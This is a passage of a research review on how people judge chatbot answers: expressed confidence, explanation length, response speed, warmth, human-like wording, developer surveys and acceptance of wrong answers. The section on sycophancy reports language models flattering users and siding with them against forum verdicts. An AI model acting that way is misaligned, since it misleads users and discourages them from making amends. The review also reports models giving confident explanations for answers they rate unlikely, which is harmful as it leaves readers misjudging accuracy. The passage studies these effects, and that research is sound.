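With GPT-3.5, the readers' error was about 0.29. For all three models, the readers' error was well above that of the model's own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

The size of that overestimate depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely and was often low, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent correctly. People used to asking chatbots easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

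The second score is less open to this objection because it isn't affected by whether someone's estimates are too high overall. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
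| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, readers would rank the right answer above the wrong one in about 59 or 60 pairs. Ranking the answers by the models' own probabilities would give the correct order in 75 or more. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at this. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it to readers.

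In the second experiment, with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the models' stated confidence and the length of their explanations separately. They instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each with a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

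The wording of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. They were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure", whichever model had written them. So readers do pay attention to expressions of doubt in a chatbot's answers.

People were also more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident after none. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. The researchers suspect that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue.

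Readers may have had some reason to trust the longer explanations, since a longer explanation usually gives more reasons, and among people more reasons would normally be worth something. Some of the long versions also included a statement of confidence at both the beginning and the end. The experiment shows that longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgement, but it can't separate the effect of more words from the effect of more arguments. To do that, researchers would have to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing. Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026), in *Believing the Machine*, propose to vary the depth of an answer in one experiment and its stated confidence in another, but they have published only a plan.

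When told to sound unsure, the models also made up some odd doubts. For example, when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. But it wrote that velocity includes direction and the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. It then concluded that they would have the same velocity. A reader who knew some physics might have lost confidence in a correct answer.

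### When the wording matches the model's confidence

A chatbot would be more useful if it wrote "I am not sure" only when it assigned its answer a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this from the participants' answers they already had. They used two cut-offs to sort the model's probabilities into low, medium and high confidence, then kept only the cases where a participant had happened to see the matching wording. When the model's confidence was low, for instance, they kept only the estimates of people who had read "I am not sure".

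In the cases that remained, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People generally still did worse than the models' own probabilities. The researchers report that the result didn't depend much on where they put the cut-off points.

But the experiment did not test a chatbot whose expressions of doubt consistently matched the model's confidence. Each wording appeared equally often with every question, so "I am not sure" was just as likely to come before a high-confidence answer as a low-confidence one. Participants therefore could not learn to take the phrase seriously. Real users might rely more on meaningful expressions of doubt after seeing them prove right, or might stop noticing them after many repetitions. Other researchers have tried first-person expressions of doubt as a remedy with people who had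 to act on the answers.

Knowing which answers to doubt also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made no difference to their accuracy. This is unsurprising, since most of them didn't know the subjects and had nothing else to consult. Outside an experiment, a warning such as "I am not sure" is useful only if the reader then looks the answer up or asks somebody.

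Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models write confident explanations for answers to which they give a low probability. The first is that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so a model trained on human preferences learns to write them, whether or not they are well grounded. The second is that models generate text one token at a time. Once a model has written "The answer is Sydney", the most probable next words are ones that support it, just as most texts that open with a claim go on to defend it.

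All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt more often or make fewer mistakes. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with them to find out whether readers judge their answers any better. Fewer mistakes alone wouldn't be enough, because a reader who accepts everything a model writes still accepts its remaining errors.

### Quick answers and slow ones

People also infer confidence from nonverbal behaviour. For example, they usually assume that a colleague who answers at once is sure. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested whether people judge machines the same way. They ran seven experiments, each with between 52 and 113 participants.

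In the first experiment, participants watched what they were told was either another person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way for both. Participants rated quicker choices as more confident, and this effect was somewhat stronger for the robot.

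The robot also seemed more confident overall, with an average rating of 54 compared with 46 for the person, although they performed identically. In another experiment, the task was to choose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and the algorithm again seemed more confident than the person to participants watching. The difference was not significant when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. This fits the machine heuristic, since people associate machines with exactness more than sensitivity.

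In another experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one of which was right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. Colombatto and Fleming then made them equally accurate without telling the participants, who still judged the previously better one to be more confident. People apparently interpret a system's behaviour according to what they already believe about its ability.

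People don't always trust someone who seems confident; they can think a salesman is completely sure of himself and also wrong. In these experiments, though, confidence and trust did go together. Participants in the first experiment also rated the robot as more trustworthy, and those in another were more willing to change their own choice on an algorithm's advice than on a person's. But the participants were watching quick choices between two options, or six in the case of the faces, not reading a chatbot's prose.

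A chatbot may seem better when it answers slowly. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment by Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov in which 240 people used a chatbot for ordinary office tasks that involved drafting text, brainstorming or getting advice. The researchers delayed its answers by two, nine or 20 seconds. According to Washington Square News (2026), participants consistently rated the slower responses as more useful and intelligent, although the output was the same. Tan thinks a short pause makes an answer seem more carefully considered.

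These results may not conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. People may value the confidence a quick choice suggests when somebody picks an image, but the thought a slow answer suggests when somebody writes a plan. In seven earlier studies with 1,928 participants in total, people judged slow predictions less accurate when they came from an algorithm, but more accurate when they came from a human. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they seem to have thought that effort improves only a person's prediction. If so, Tan and Nov's participants were judging the chatbot more as they would a person than a forecasting program. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared the two directly.

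Many recent models generate reasoning before they answer. This takes time and can improve the answer, so a delay might be a useful signal. But users can't tell whether a chatbot is slow for this reason, because the server is busy, or because somebody programmed it to wait, as in Tan and Nov's experiment.

### Model text against search snippets

In January 2024, Australian researchers tested whether chatbot prose produces unearned trust. Their 199 participants in the United States showed no sign of trusting it more than other text with the same content. The researchers asked three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an encyclopedia of an imaginary world. Each participant saw short answers attributed to an "AI-assistant" and decided whether to accept them. ChatGPT had written the answers for half of the participants, and the others read snippets that Google's search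 engine had taken from websites. Participants gained five cents for a correct response, lost five for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

After the first question, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.04 for the ChatGPT text and 4.99 for the snippets. Both groups accepted the advice about equally often on all three questions. Trust fell in both groups as people learned that some of the advice was wrong.

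With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference after the first question between 0.23 points in favour of the snippets and 0.33 points in favour of ChatGPT. That rules out a large advantage for the ChatGPT text, at least with these questions.

The researchers also report that trust fell more between the first and second questions in the ChatGPT group, from 5.04 to 4.69, while it hardly changed in the Google group. This result is hard to interpret because the reported test statistic is much too small for the reported significance level. If the drop is real, the wording may have contributed. ChatGPT falsely answered that Aldo Cataldi "is widely believed to be" the author, and praised his imagination. The researchers put the same false name into the Google snippet, but the snippet also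 gave the years in which he made the book and its number of pages, which made it sound more like the work of someone who had seen the book.

The main reason for caution about the result is that both groups read short, well-written paragraphs, so the experiment varied where the text came from but hardly varied its fluency. Both versions of the false answer could have misled people equally because they were well written. In another experiment, readers found text from a language model clearer and more engaging than text by humans, but no more competent or trustworthy. Perhaps once a text is good enough, better writing makes it more pleasant to read but not more believable.

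The experiment also left out much of what using a chatbot involves. The model was an early one, and its answers were only a few sentences long, which left little room for the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found. Participants didn't know that a language model had written the text, and they couldn't ask a question in their own words and watch the reply appear. The researchers suggest that this exchange might affect trust in ways a fixed paragraph can't.

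## Experiments on human-like presentation

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations with people. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", a rule for sentences with "you" and a later "me" took the words in between and produced "What makes you think I hate you?" If no rule applied, the program printed a reply such as "Please go on".

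ELIZA was as inspectable as the shop's billing program, since anyone with the script could find the rule behind a reply. Yet Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. Ten years later he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She knew it was a program, but apparently still wanted to tell it something private. That doesn't prove she thought ELIZA had a mind, because anyone might want privacy while typing personal things in front of their boss.

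Weizenbaum thought that once someone explained a program like ELIZA plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". If he was right, inspection should protect people from being misled by human-like presentation. Nobody can yet give users of today's chatbots an explanation as complete as ELIZA's script, so they have less of this protection.

### Two theories of why people treat machines as human

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one experiment they discussed, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. People show the same politeness when a colleague asks them in person how a presentation went. The participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. On this theory,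 a social cue such as a voice or a question triggers a habit, even if the user doesn't believe that the machine has feelings.

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a broader theory in which three factors affect how likely people are to anthropomorphise. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, especially those that resemble humans. Second, they want to understand and predict what is around them, so they will attribute intentions to something that behaves unpredictably. Third, they want company, so lonely people should anthropomorphise more.

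The second factor suggests that people may anthropomorphize software partly because they can't inspect it. Someone who wonders why a chatbot wrote £54 has no formula to look at, so "it thought I had spent less" may be the best explanation they can find.

The two theories differ on whether information will help. If people treat chatbots socially out of habit, telling them that a chatbot is only a machine may change little, because they already know. If they do it because they lack a better explanation, a good account of how the model works should help. Neither theory implies that people will trust a more human-like system more, since people trust some humans a great deal and others hardly at all, and often prefer a calculator to a human for arithmetic.

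### A conversational chatbot that gives absurd health advice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment for Penn State. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one of several sample questions and got a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was as inaccurate as the ginger claim.

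Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less strongly participants held this belief. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored because it responds to the user's exact question.

The explanation can hold even when people know the chatbot is a machine. Someone with a question about cancer might hesitate to rely on a machine because illness seems to call for human judgement. A friendly, specific reply makes that objection feel less relevant. The person can still trust the chatbot because of the favourable half of the heuristic, the belief that machines are exact and unbiased.

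This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less well than it supports the effect. The researchers varied the style of the answers but could only measure what participants believed about machines. A pleasant reply might have made people think better of machines and also made them believe the claim about ginger, without the first causing the second. Reminding half the participants beforehand that machines lack judgement would test the explanation more directly. McVerry also reports only the direction of the effect, so it could be large or small.

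In the second part of the experiment, Liao and Sundar varied whether participants could check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a verification button before going on, a third could click one if they wanted, and a fourth had neither an icon nor a button. The warning icon alone didn't lower trust, and neither did a button that participants ignored. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button. Nearly half of the participants who had a choice clicked it.

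People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, a problem that also affected Ding and colleagues' experiment on citations. The group required to click is more informative because it included both trusting and doubtful people, but McVerry doesn't report its results separately. Every answer was false, so participants who trusted the chatbot less after checking were right to do so, but the experiment can't show whether checking a true answer would have left their trust intact.

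### Voice and the word "I"

A conversational style combines many cues, so it is hard to say which matter. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) isolated two, speech and the word "I". Their 2,165 participants in the United States put 20 set questions to what looked like a language model. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, for example what temperature chicken needs to reach. Half of the participants read the answers, and the other half also heard a computer-generated female voice speak them. In each group, the answers began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest, followed by identical information.

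Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. But they didn't rate it as more trustworthy overall, and they were no more or less inclined to check its answers elsewhere.

The voice may have worked through repetition rather than by sounding human. It spoke words that were also on the screen, so these participants took in each answer twice, and people tend to believe statements more when they have seen or heard them before. A group that read every answer twice in silence would help separate the two explanations.

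The word "I" did not affect how human-like the system seemed or how trustworthy it seemed overall. According to the paper's abstract, it increased trust only in the medication context, where participants rated answers with "I" as more accurate and less risky to rely on. They rated career answers with "I" as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may have made the system seem like an expert on medicines but made its career advice seem more like an opinion. With five topics and several ratings, though, some differences could be due to chance. Participants may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

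They also found that participants who gave the system a higher score for human-likeness rated it as more trustworthy, but this doesn't prove that anthropomorphism produces trust. One of the five qualities that made up the human-likeness score was competence, so anyone who thought the system was good at its job would have given it higher marks on both scales, even if they didn't think it was at all like a person.

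Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues, a voice and the use of "I", on 1,530 American adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like and less trustworthy than older people did, and rated its answers as less accurate. The voice still raised perceived accuracy similarly in every generation, and "I" again had no general effect. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to say they would check information about medicines and health, while the youngest group were more likely to say they would check information about cooking.

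### Warmth

Warmth is more likely than "I" to affect behaviour, because it runs through the whole answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested its effect on 199 people, who answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a chatbot could easily give Asian elephants, whose later test became more famous. The chatbot gave each participant three correct answers and three wrong ones.

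Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words throughout, and ended by offering to explore the topic together. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it (an estimated effect of 0.72 on the log-odds scale). Someone with a 50 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral version would have about a 67 per cent chance of accepting it from the warm one.

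Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for correct answers was almost as large, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance, so the data fit the simpler interpretation that people agree more with a warm chatbot whether or not it is right. Across all answers, the effect was positive but not significant, so another experiment of this size might well fail to detect it.

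Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is compatible with the result on agreement because each question had four options, so someone who switched from another wrong answer to the chatbot's would agree with it more without scoring any worse. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

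Warmth also didn't make people check less. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited one. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources. When asked how they had decided what to believe, only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner. Four of them held it against the chatbot, and one complained that it was often wrong despite being so cheerful. The researchers take the small number as a sign that warmth influenced people without their noticing. Nass and Moon's theory would predict this, but people also leave things out of survey answers for more ordinary reasons.

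Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a wider range in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed a Gemini model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, varying the two independently to make nine combinations. 58 people tried all nine in conversations about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

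| Change from minimal to maximal | Rated human-likeness (7-point scale) | Rated trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.3 |

Competence made people trust the chatbot. Warmth made it seem more human and also increased trust somewhat, but only between the minimal and medium levels of warmth. Making a fairly friendly chatbot even friendlier may therefore do little to increase the trust people report.

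In another experiment, 57 people tried chatbots with different degrees of cognitive and affective empathy. A reply with cognitive empathy shows an understanding of what the user is going through, while a reply with affective empathy expresses the same feeling, as when a chatbot writes that it is sad too. Both kinds made the chatbot seem more human. Cognitive empathy also raised trust by about half a point, but affective empathy had no measurable effect on trust.

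The study's design partly explains the large effect of competence. A chatbot instructed to be minimally competent probably gave poor answers, and participants could easily compare these with good answers because they saw both within about an hour. Outside the laboratory, chatbot users mostly see answers that sound competent, even though some are wrong. The participants were also young, with an average age of 21. Kadambi and colleagues asked about trust but didn't test whether participants accepted particular wrong answers, so their results don't rule out the effect that Yazan and colleagues found.

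### Human-like descriptions

People also often hear AI described in human terms before they use it. Advertisements and news articles say that systems "know", "decide" or "understand". This wording attributes human abilities to the systems, whereas the labels "algorithm" and "chatbot" change only the name. Many critics worry that such descriptions make the public trust the systems too much.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like language makes people trust a product more. They invented 16 products, including a shopping assistant, a legal adviser and a self-driving lorry, and wrote two short descriptions of each, one in human-like language and one without it. The 954 participants saw pairs of similar products, one described in each way, and answered one or both of two questions: which product they would be more likely to trust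 for their own use, and which they thought would work better for users in general.

When asked about their own use, participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51 per cent) and the other 2,441 times (49 per cent). If every choice is treated as independent, the true share for the human-like description could plausibly lie between about 49.6 and 52.4 per cent, which rules out a large average effect.

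The average may hide differences between products. People tended to prefer the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and of systems that recommended hobbies or investments. They preferred the plain descriptions of drones in the first of two rounds, but not in the second, which used a different kind of human-like language. With so many comparisons, a few differences would probably appear by chance.

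Forcing people to choose also made the experiment less sensitive. Many participants distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less harm if it failed. One preferred a system that dealt with hobbies to one that dealt with money, and another would rather let AI transport goods than people. People weighing such risks might hardly notice whether a product "decides" or "calculates". The design was realistic in this respect, though, since people outside an experiment also care more about what a product does than about the verbs in its advertisement.

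In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger treatment than a few words in an advertisement. They made three videos, each just under five minutes long, with the same introduction, narrator and style. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of the videos or none, then asked to what extent they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

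The companion video raised the average rating to 2.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 in the other groups. The increase persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. But the tool video produced the most trust in what language models write, with an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the companion video. Viewers of the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched no video.

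Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. The test used Theta, the made-up language model from Kim and colleagues' experiment, and eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it didn't make them follow Theta more. Participants chose Theta's answer about 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 74 per cent after the tool video, 75 per cent after the machine video and 76 per cent after no video. None of these differences was significant.

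The machine video affected behaviour in one way, by making participants less likely to choose Theta's answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Those who had watched the video chose that answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for participants overall. When the explanation was consistent, they followed it about as often as everyone else. They seem to have become more sensitive to a warning sign rather than more suspicious of everything. This gives modest support to Weizenbaum's idea that explaining how a program works protects people from misplaced belief.

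In this experiment, the extra caution couldn't improve anyone's score much, because the researchers had made half of the self-contradictory answers correct. Caution would be more useful with a real model if its wrong answers contradict themselves more often than its right ones.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

People often win trust by agreeing with others, and chatbots agree with their users a lot. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common it was in 11 language models. One test used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models' answers contradicted that verdict 51 per cent of the time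 on average.

The researchers then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a language model for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

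People trusted the agreeable model more in both experiments. Their confidence in its ability and reliability was 6 to 8 per cent higher, and their belief in its honesty and good character was 6 to 9 per cent higher. They rated its responses 9 per cent better, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends, and more convinced that they had been in the right, by 62 per cent in the imagined quarrel and 25 per cent in the real one.

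The experiments compared the agreeable model with one that opposed the participant, not with a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying agreement. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so the agreeable model may sometimes have been correct. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of unearned trust, because forum readers had judged against the person whose side the model took.

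The first experiment also varied human-like style independently of agreement. Each reply came in a machine-like version and in a version that sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly version didn't change participants' views of the quarrel, but it raised their opinion of the model's moral character by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the model disagreed with them. It had no such effect when the model agreed. Friendliness may make disagreement less unpleasant and add little when the model already agrees with the user.

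Participants described the agreeable model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other one. People can take friendship into account when a best friend sides with them, but if they believe a machine has no reason to take sides, they may treat its agreement as an impartial judgment. In this case, the part of the machine heuristic that credits machines with objectivity seems to do more harm than any belief that the chatbot is human.

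Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, and describe three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

### When seeming human doesn't increase trust

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who attribute more of a mind to a chatbot trust it more, as measured by how much they follow its advice. The 410 participants rated how capable a language model was of consciousness and a range of other mental states. They then made a series of decisions and could revise each one after seeing advice from a language model.

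People who thought the model was more intelligent, such as better at reasoning and planning, were much more likely to take its advice. Those who thought it was more capable of experience, such as having emotions, were less likely to. The researchers also found strong evidence that people who considered the model more conscious did not take more of its advice. Their statistical method can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which is more informative than failing to find one.

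These results are correlations, because Colombatto and colleagues didn't control what participants believed about the model. People who attribute emotions to chatbots may differ from others in many ways, including how much they listen to advice in general. But believing that a chatbot has emotions may itself reduce reliance. A machine that could be sad or offended would no longer seem exact and unbiased, so users might lose the reassurance they get from the machine heuristic.

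The companion video may have had so little effect on behaviour because it made people attribute both more intelligence and more experience to language models. If attributing intelligence encourages reliance and attributing experience discourages it, the two effects could cancel out, leaving the small differences that Chen and colleagues observed. Nobody has tested this guess by raising one attribution while holding the other constant. The results on empathy fit the same pattern, because people trusted a chatbot more when it showed that it understood them, but not when it shared their feelings.

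Some evidence about wording also contradicts what critics of human-like language would expect. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people found career advice less accurate and riskier when the system used "I" than when it called itself "the system". If "I" did make the advice sound like an opinion, human-like wording can reduce trust as well as increase it. The sample of 2,165 people was large, but the result concerns only one of the five topics, and "I" had the reverse effect on another.

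### Liking, stated trust and wrong answers

Some of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once they are sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Human-like presentation increased it | No increase, or the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Warmth made people feel closer to the chatbot (Kadambi and colleagues); agreement made them keener to use it again (Cheng and colleagues) | The machine video improved people's feelings about language models compared with no video (Chen and colleagues) |
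| Stated trust | Conversational style made false health claims more credible (McVerry); a voice raised perceived accuracy (Cohn and colleagues); warmth had a small effect (Kadambi and colleagues); agreement raised trust (Cheng and colleagues) | A voice didn't raise overall trustworthiness (Cohn and colleagues); human-like product descriptions made no difference on average (Inie and colleagues); trust was lower after the companion video than after the tool video (Chen and colleagues) |
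| Accepting wrong answers | Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers (Yazan and colleagues) | The companion video didn't change overall reliance on a chatbot that was often wrong (Chen and colleagues) |

Cues in the conversation had larger effects than descriptions outside it. Users see a warm, chatty or agreeable reply while they are deciding what to believe, whereas they have to remember a product description or video and apply it. The word "I" is the exception among the conversational cues, perhaps because people are so used to it.

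The bottom row matters most for over-reliance and has the least evidence. Liao and Sundar's participants rated false claims but didn't have to act on them, and most of the other researchers didn't record whether people followed a wrong answer. The one positive result comes from a study with 199 participants and six questions.

Stated trust can't fill this gap because it doesn't change in line with what people do or decide. The agreeable model raised trust by less than a tenth but changed people's views of their own quarrels by a quarter or more. The tool video raised trust compared with the companion video, but in the later experiment its viewers followed Theta no more often than anyone else. A trust questionnaire would have understated the agreeable model's influence and overstated the tool video's.

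## What people say they trust, and what they do with wrong answers

Most software developers now use AI at work, but few say they trust it unconditionally. Yet in experiments, people who consult a chatbot accept most of its wrong answers. These findings conflict partly because surveys and experiments measure different things in different people. The rest of the conflict seems to come from how people judge individual answers.

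### What developers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its 2026 survey collected about 30,900 responses from 169 countries between June and August. According to ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news site, nearly half of the respondents said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6 per cent said they trusted it for important decisions. When evaluating code or technical answers from AI, 78.7 per cent said clear sources were important or very important.

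Trust that depends on verification isn't much trust, as with the spreadsheet user who had read the formula. Still, the developers' answers suggest that being able to check matters more to them than it did to the general participants in the experiments on explanations. The answers support the idea that people trust inspectable software more, but they show only what developers say they value. People don't always use what they say is important, and the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom checked the citations they were shown.

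The previous survey asked about accuracy and had more respondents, with over 49,000 responses according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that 46 per cent didn't trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31 per cent in 2024. The share who did trust it fell from 43 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76 to 84 per cent.

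The 33 per cent and 6.6 per cent figures come from different questions, so they do not show that trust fell by that much in a year. A developer can believe that AI output is usually accurate and still not want to leave an important decision to it. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026, so even the figures on use are hard to compare across years.

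The respondents were also self-selected. Waters (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruited them mainly through its own channels, so people who use the site a lot were more likely to see the survey. Developers who now take every question to a chatbot may hardly visit the site. If so, the survey would contain too many sceptics, and a large sample wouldn't correct for that.

People who use AI more also say they trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of daily users trusted it in 2025, compared with 30 per cent of weekly users. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who distrusted it may have used it less. Experienced developers typically express the most distrust, perhaps because they recognise more of AI's mistakes.

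Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reported a smaller survey of just over 1,100 developers. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if developers worry about unchecked code. In the survey, 96 per cent of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code, and 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's official history). If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 per cent neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it.

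The wording may exaggerate this gap and make developers sound more careless than they are. Developers could say they don't "fully" trust AI code even if they trust it almost completely, and that they don't "always" check it even if they skip the check only for spelling corrections. Both figures are also self-reported. None of these surveys included the general public or tracked whether people actually accepted or rejected answers.

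### Following a chatbot on trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) observed what people did with a chatbot's answers to seven problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct price is 5 cents.

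In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the language model on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so they weren't accepting answers blindly.

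The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, though, because many people would have reached its wrong answer by themselves. Participants who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of the problems where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent of those where it was set to give a wrong one, including problems on which they never opened it. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered the share of problems solved by about 14 percentage points, and access to a right one raised it by about 25.

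Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it did slightly better overall than people without it, at about 51 per cent. If they behaved the same way however reliable it was, they would break even when it was right on a fraction r of the problems, where

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) = 45.8, so r ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that was right more often than participants were on their own would raise their scores, even though they accepted most of its mistakes. But their confidence rose from 65 to 77 out of 100, more than their accuracy did, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

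Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, which goes further than their data allow. A participant might work through the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly arrive at 10 cents, and then see the chatbot agree. That person reached the wrong answer independently. To separate the two cases, the researchers would need to record what people thought before they opened the chatbot, as studies of the weight of advice do.

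Incentives and feedback led people to reject many more wrong answers. In the third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned $0.20 for each question they got right plus entry into a $20 lottery, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2 per cent instead of 87.6, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious in general.

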